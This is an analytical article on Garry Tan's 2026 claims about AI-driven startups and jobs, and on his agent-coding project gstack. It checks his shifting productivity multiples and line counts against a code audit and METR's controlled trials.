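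| Summer 2026 | Startups That Want to Sell to Huge Companies | Harshita Arora and Brad Flora | Win large corporate contracts with a small team |
| Winter 2027 | The $15-an-Hour Expert | Brad Flora | Hire people without credentials and give them AI |

Friedman also wrote "SaaS Challengers" for Summer 2026, asking for cheaper rivals to established subscription software. *Y Combinator Summer 2026* quotes him as saying that AI has cut the cost of producing software by 10 to 100 times. If he is right, the challengers will soon face cheap rivals too. Tan seemed to accept this in August. He doubted that software priced purely per user would still exist in five to ten years, and he advised founders to find protection competitors couldn't easily copy, such as data or network effects.

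Tan's requests in 2026 were for low-pesticide farming and for software to help investigators pursue fraud against the government. He wrote none of the eleven requests on the Winter 2027 list, and none of them calls for a tiny team. Several concern robots, data centres and space, which need a lot of capital. Flora's "$15-an-Hour Expert" depends on hiring people, such as a good customer service worker who might use AI to advise on mergers or global trade.

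### Competition, jobs and the pace of change

Another Winter 2027 request, Jon Xu's "Own Your Intelligence", points out that nearly every company building with AI rents its models from a large lab. Tan sees competition as the answer to the danger of depending on one supplier. At SXSW he said that a year or two earlier he had been "really really worried" that one or two organisations would pull far ahead and control the most powerful AI. He was now more relaxed, because he could switch from Claude to OpenAI's Codex within seconds and get equally good results. YC's youngest startups mainly used OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were increasingly using open models too, which anyone can download and run.

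Customers' ability to switch labs limits what a lab can charge. It helps them less when the lab enters their market. Cursor came up in the SXSW discussion as an example, since it was once Anthropic's biggest customer and is now its direct competitor. Tan and Gurley also discussed the possibility that a lab might raise prices once its customers could no longer leave. Both supported open models as a safeguard, and YC holds that governments sometimes have to step in to keep a market competitive.

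Tan is also optimistic about jobs. In *Y Combinator CEO Garry Tan* (2025), an interview with Shane Parrish, he described engineers at large technology companies as "hoarded resources", paid enormous salaries to work on software that never improves. He would rather they solved new problems, and he has presented founding a company as an option for engineers the big companies no longer want.

So far, mostly younger people are taking this route. Tan told Warner in October 2025 that the number of 18- to 22-year-olds at YC had more than doubled in a year, while the number aged 25 to 30 had fallen by 10 or 20% because many of them were "hanging on for dear life" to their jobs. YC is far too small to absorb many laid-off engineers. It runs four batches a year of about 200 companies, which at two founders each is about 1,600 people, while US technology companies cut more than 126,000 jobs in 2025.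 Laid-off engineers could start companies without YC, as most founders do, but most startups fail.

His broader argument relies on the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people used much more steam power once it became cheaper. Tan similarly expects people to find far more uses for intelligence as it gets cheaper, including curing cancer. He said at SXSW, "We're not trying to kill all the jobs".

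Jevons was writing about the use of coal, not the jobs of coal workers. Cheap intelligence may well be used much more, but AI could supply nearly all of the increase. If each engineer can produce ten times as much software, the number of engineering jobs will hold steady only if customers want ten times as much. If revenue per employee rose from Salesforce's $500,000 to the $10 million in Tan's forecast, total revenue would have to grow twentyfold to keep the same number of people employed.

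His heating example is an even stronger argument against him. The extra $5 or $6 that makes the market attractive is money that firms now pay receptionists and schedulers. Some of those workers may find better jobs, and customers may get cheaper repairs, but the startup's revenue grows by replacing the workers' wages. Carta concluded that smaller startups were good for companies and "bad for candidates" trying to get hired.

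Tan is less certain about the longer term. He told Warner that the outcome would be unpredictable if AI far exceeded human abilities, wondered whether there would still be jobs, and hoped that society could reorganise itself around abundance over 30 to 50 years. In August 2026 he said that change would come more slowly than people expected because of inertia in governments, large companies and society, and that a full transformation might take 20 years.

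This is compatible with his forecast for 2027 and 2028. A few ten-person companies could reach $100 million while the shipping industry still emails spreadsheets of quotes, as Tan says it does now. Some workers, such as those who answer phones for heating companies, may have much less time than the 20 years estimated for the whole economy, since Avoca is already selling to their employers.

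## 2026: Tan's own coding with AI agents

Tan had hardly programmed for 13 years when he started again in January 2026. He credits Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and a conversation with Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. In StationLM's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a transcript of a Lightcone episode from May, Tan recalls Cherny saying that his team no longer wrote any code. Tan realised that he had the same laptop and the same prompt, so he could work that way too.

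When Tan spoke at SXSW on 14 March, he was 55 days in. In *A Conversation with Garry Tan*, he described starting about ten agents before 8 a.m., checking on them during a day of meetings and giving them new instructions on the way home. He was sleeping about four hours a night and said he had "cyber psychosis".

He also said that when people first started talking about vibe coding it "wasn't that useful and it was hype", and that the tools had caught up around Thanksgiving 2025. But on the March 2025 Lightcone episode, a month after Karpathy coined the term, Tan had called it the dominant way to code. These two descriptions of early 2025 are hard to reconcile. The later one is more believable because he was using the tools every day by then, though it also suits his new argument that everything changed in November. If it is right, his remark to CNBC about founders not needing 50 or 100 engineers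 was premature, since those founders were using the tools he later called hype.

### Rebuilding Posterous

Tan's first project was Garry's List, a political website about California. One of his causes was algebra, which he said many children in San Francisco's public middle schools couldn't study. The site needed a blogging platform, so he rebuilt Posterous, the startup he had sold to Twitter.

Tan has given different accounts of the resources needed to build the original. At SXSW he said it took $10 million, ten people and two years. In May he said it took $4 million, six or seven people and about a year and a half. The first account works out to 240 person-months and the second to roughly 117. Both are far more than he said he needed for the new version, which took him about five days and a $200 Claude subscription.

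The May account also mentions Posthaven, which is a better comparison. Tan and Brett Gibson built it as a new version of Posterous after Twitter shut the original down, in about three months and for about $100,000. Two people without AI had therefore already cut the work to about six person-months, around a twentieth of the lower estimate for the original. They knew exactly what to build, and they didn't have to pay for years of hiring, finding users and running one of the 200 most visited sites on the internet.

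Six months of work is about 125 working days, so five days is about 25 times faster. Some of that speedup must come from Tan building the same product for the third time. But he says the new site has a system that researches and drafts articles, which Posterous never had.

### How gstack works

gstack grew out of prompts that Tan was tired of retyping and had saved in Apple Notes. It is a collection of "skills", text files of instructions that a coding agent loads when the user types a command. One early skill told Claude to draw diagrams of the data flows and error messages before writing any code, because Tan found that it then made fewer mistakes and left less unfinished. Another reviews a plan as an ambitious chief executive might. It borrows an exercise from Brian Chesky of Airbnb, who imagines what a hotel stay would be like with six stars, then seven, and so on up to ten.

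Tan next added a tester. He had about 15 finished features to check by hand, and Claude's own connection to the Chrome browser took two or three seconds for every step. He asked Claude to build a small program around Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling browsers, and the program cut each step to about 200 milliseconds. Agents could now open a site, click through it and fix the bugs they found, and Tan went from running six at once to twelve.

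McGluut's *gstack*, a modified copy of the project that keeps Tan's introduction, follows one example, a user's app for daily calendar briefings, from idea to release.

1. The "office hours" skill asks for specific problems. The user has several Google calendars with out-of-date events and wrong locations. Claude replies that this sounds more like a personal chief of staff, challenges four of the user's assumptions, offers three approaches and recommends starting with the briefing alone. It saves the result as a design document.
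2. The chief executive skill reads that document and questions whether the project is the right size.
3. The engineering manager skill draws the data flows and lists possible failures, security concerns and the tests the app will need.
4. The user approves the plan, and Claude writes 2,400 lines across 11 files in about eight minutes.
5. A review skill fixes two problems by itself. It also finds a race condition, a bug that depends on which of two operations finishes first, and asks the user to approve a fix.
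6. The tester opens the app in a real browser, then finds and fixes another bug.
7. The release skill runs the tests, which have gone from 42 to 51, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the new code into the project.

The user makes decisions about the product and approves one bug fix, but never has to read the code. This is still vibe coding by Karpathy's definition, with tests and automated reviews replacing a human reader. However, if Claude misunderstands the task, it may write the wrong code, write tests that check for the wrong result, and approve both in its review. Tan partly addresses this with a skill that sends the work to OpenAI's Codex, which he considers better at the hardest problems. He first aimed for tests covering all of the code and now thinks 80 to 90% is usually best.

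### Adoption and cost

gstack spread quickly after Tan published it on 12 March. Users of GitHub, the site where most open-source projects are hosted, can "star" a project to bookmark it or show approval. Tan reported about 9,700 stars at SXSW two days later. TBPN Digest gave 60,000 stars and 30,000 daily users on 1 April, and Galstian (2026), in *Garry Tan's gstack hits 89.7K stars*, gave 89,700 stars on 5 May.

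Stars are a poor measure of usage because people can give one with a single click, without installing anything. Daily users would be much better evidence, but it is unclear how Tan counted them. gstack's usage reporting is off by default, so a count based on it would miss most users.

The $200 subscription covered the January rebuild, but Tan's spending later rose. By May he said he was willing to spend $500 in a single day on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, as long as the work was valuable. Spending that much every day would come to about $180,000 a year. He called the approach "tokenmaxxing", and one of his co-hosts compared it to paying San Francisco rent, which looks wasteful until a founder considers what they would lose by living elsewhere.

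### Lines of code and multiples

Tan's early figure was 600,000 lines in 60 days, or 10,000 a day. An early version of the introduction to *gstack* gave 140,751 lines added in one week (about 20,000 a day), or roughly 115,000 after deletions. On 30 March he posted that he and his agents were producing 37,000 lines a day across five projects, according to QOSHE's *Y Combinator’s CEO says he ships 37,000 lines of AI code* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article. That would be about 15 features a day the size of the calendar app, at 2,400 lines each.

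He also gave several multiples, which compare different things.

| Date in 2026 | Multiple | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 2,000 | An average Anthropic engineer with a Google engineer around 2009 |
| 1 April | 90 | Tan with himself in 2013 |
| April | 810 | Tan's logical lines a day with his 2013 average |
| May | 400 | Tan with himself in 2013, also in logical lines |
| August | 400 | Anyone using agents with themselves nine months earlier |

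Tan got the 2,000 figure from recalling a blog post by the programmer Steve Yegge, not from measuring his own work. Within minutes, though, he was telling the SXSW audience that one person could do the work of 2,000. The August figure, from Z Potentials, is the strangest because its baseline, nine months earlier, was November 2025, when Claude Code was already available. The same multiple now described a far larger change in far less time, and it applied to everybody.

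Tan gives the most detail for the 810 figure. His introduction to gstack reports 11,417 logical lines of code a day in 2026 and 14 in 2013. Logical lines are meant to leave out blank lines, comments and formatting, so that a programmer can't raise the count by spreading the same code over more lines. The ratio of the 2026 figure to the 2013 figure is about 815, and the small difference from 810 presumably comes from rounding the 14.

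It also says that by 18 April he had produced 240 times as much code as in the whole of 2013. That is consistent with the daily rates, since 11,417 lines a day over the first 108 days of 2026 comes to about 1.23 million lines, and 14 a day over all of 2013 comes to about 5,100.

The May figure fits less well. It is based on the same 14 lines a day, so a multiple of 400 implies about 5,600 lines a day, half the rate in the introduction. The multiple of 90 is even harder to reconcile. Tan says that counting logical lines cut his 2013 total by about 70%, which means he wrote about 47 ordinary lines a day that year. On the day he claimed to be 90 times as productive, he also claimed 36,000 lines a day, about 770 times his 2013 rate. He must have been using a different baseline or period.

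### The 2013 baseline

The 14 lines are an average over every day of 2013, when Tan was also a partner at YC. He described himself as part-time that year, though in the same episode he said he had been writing code about two-thirds of the time. The count covers 40 public and private repositories under his GitHub account, including Bookface, and leaves out one demo.

About 5,100 logical lines is very little for 2013. TBPN Digest reports that Tan built both Bookface and Posthaven that year, and his share of the code was probably larger than that even if Gibson wrote most of Posthaven. GitHub credits Tan with 772 contributions in 2013, which would average fewer than seven logical lines each. Perhaps some of the code was in repositories outside his own account.

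By the same measure, he had made 1,237 contributions in the first months of 2026. If that count ran to the end of March, his daily rate was about 6.5 times that of 2013. A contribution can be a corrected typo or an entire feature, so the true gain may differ, but 6.5 is far below 810.

A more useful baseline is Tan's own peak output by hand. At SXSW he said that he wrote perhaps 100 or 200 useful lines a day when he was on stimulants and working up to 20 hours a day. He has also said that professional engineers average 30 to 50 lines a day. Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, puts most days at 50 or 60.

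| Baseline | Lines a day | Multiple at 11,417 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's 2013 average | 14 | 815 |
| Professional average, according to Tan | 30–50 | 228–381 |
| Most days, according to Willison | 50–60 | 190–228 |
| Tan at his most intense | 100–200 | 57–114 |

The last row may be slightly unfair to Tan, because his 100 to 200 lines might shrink if he counted them as logical lines. If they shrank by 70%, like his 2013 code, the multiple would be between 190 and 381. But he specified useful lines, so he may already have allowed for this.

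The kind of code has changed too. Tan says he used to write as few tests as he could because he found them boring, whereas his agents write tests for nearly everything. Tests are valuable, but they add lines of code without adding features for users. The introduction that gives the 810 figure also reports more than 40 finished features in 60 days and includes the question of how one person can produce as much as "a team of twenty". Twenty is close to the 25 times suggested by the Posthaven comparison and is much easier to believe than 810.

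### Gregorein's audit

Two days after Tan's post about 37,000 lines, a Polish developer known as Gregorein published a review of the code that Tan's site sent to visitors. Loading the page took 169 requests and 6.42 megabytes. Hacker News, YC's discussion site, needed seven requests and 12 kilobytes, but it is almost entirely text, so it is not a very useful comparison.

The site sent every visitor 28 test files, totaling about 300 kilobytes, that only developers needed. It also loaded 78 JavaScript controllers, pieces of code for features such as image generation and voice extraction that didn't appear on the homepage. It had its logo in eight formats, one of them an empty file. It loaded a large text editor on a page that visitors could only read, and some images lacked the descriptions that blind readers rely on.

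The largest problem, and probably the easiest to fix, was two uncompressed images that took up about 4 megabytes. Modern formats would have reduced them to 300 kilobytes and the whole page to about 2.7 megabytes.

Gregorein could see only what reached the browser, so he couldn't judge the server code or the database, where a mistake could lose or expose data. He examined a single site and didn't compare it with similar ones written by hand, many of which are bloated too. Most of the problems he found make a page slow and wasteful but don't stop it from working. That may explain why they were missed by a tester that clicks through features to see whether they work. The audit is good evidence that a high line count can include a lot of waste, but weak evidence about the reliability of Tan's software overall.

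Elvis Sun, a developer and founder, replied that checking code line by line was becoming outdated. He argued that programmers should build systems in which agents monitor error rates and user behaviour and improve the product themselves, and that Tan's agent would have corrected these mistakes once it had the usage data. It might have, but an outsider using a browser found them first. Gregorein, who also uses AI tools, argued that they still need a skilled engineer.

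### The dispute over line counts

Programmers objected to counting lines of code long before AI agents existed. In *Differences in the Definition and Calculation of the LOC Metric*, Siket, Beszédes and Taylor found that definitions and methods of calculation vary widely, and called using the measure to judge programmers' productivity "highly questionable". A good programmer may solve a problem in 50 lines where a worse one needs 500, and may be most productive on a day spent deleting code. Removing the unnecessary controllers from Tan's homepage would improve it, but would count as negative output by this measure.

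Tan accepts that AI inflates raw line counts, but he says that counting logical lines corrects for this and still shows a very large gain. When he recounted, his AI-written code shrank only a little while his 2013 code shrank by 70%, so the multiple over 2013 went up. He thinks people pad their code more than models do because people have employers to impress.

This answers only part of the objection. A logical count removes padding, but it counts a duplicate function or an unwanted feature the same as a useful one. Tan himself says Claude may build the wrong thing if the user steers it badly. A bug and its fix also count alike, since both add lines.

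Willison, who wasn't discussing Tan, offers a partial defence of the measure. He argues that before agents, one person could write only so much finished code, and 200 lines was an incredibly good day. If an engineer can now produce a thousand lines a day that are just as well tested and easy to maintain, the improvement is real. A thousand lines is five times the output of a very good day before agents, and about 18 times that of an ordinary one.

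Willison says that meeting the condition about quality takes a great deal of skill and experience. He can produce code a hundred times faster but can't keep a hundred times as much of it in his head, so he thinks companies still need teams of engineers to share the mental load. He also worries that when a feature takes five minutes to build, programmers stop asking whether it belongs in the product. Work can also pile up at the review stage, as it has in Tan's own project, gstack, which had 200 open pull requests for him to deal with on 1 April.

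### Measured speed-ups

Controlled trials have found much smaller effects. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools they used are now well out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to be careful with anyone's estimate of their own productivity.

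METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and described its early results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Among developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, and the range again included no effect.

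METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. Developers who run several agents on different tasks at once, as Tan does, are also hard to time. Even so, someone who takes 38% less time is only working about 1.6 times as fast.

Anthropic has reported a larger gain inside the company, although not from a controlled trial. According to Fortune (2026), it reported an eightfold increase in lines of code but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement", because lines of code measure volume rather than quality. Anthropic makes Claude Code and has every reason to promote it, yet its figure is about one hundredth of Tan's 810. Fortune also cautioned against drawing business lessons from the results of an elite developer working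 on an open-source project he had created himself. The same caution applies to Tan, an experienced programmer who was building his own blogging platform for the third time.
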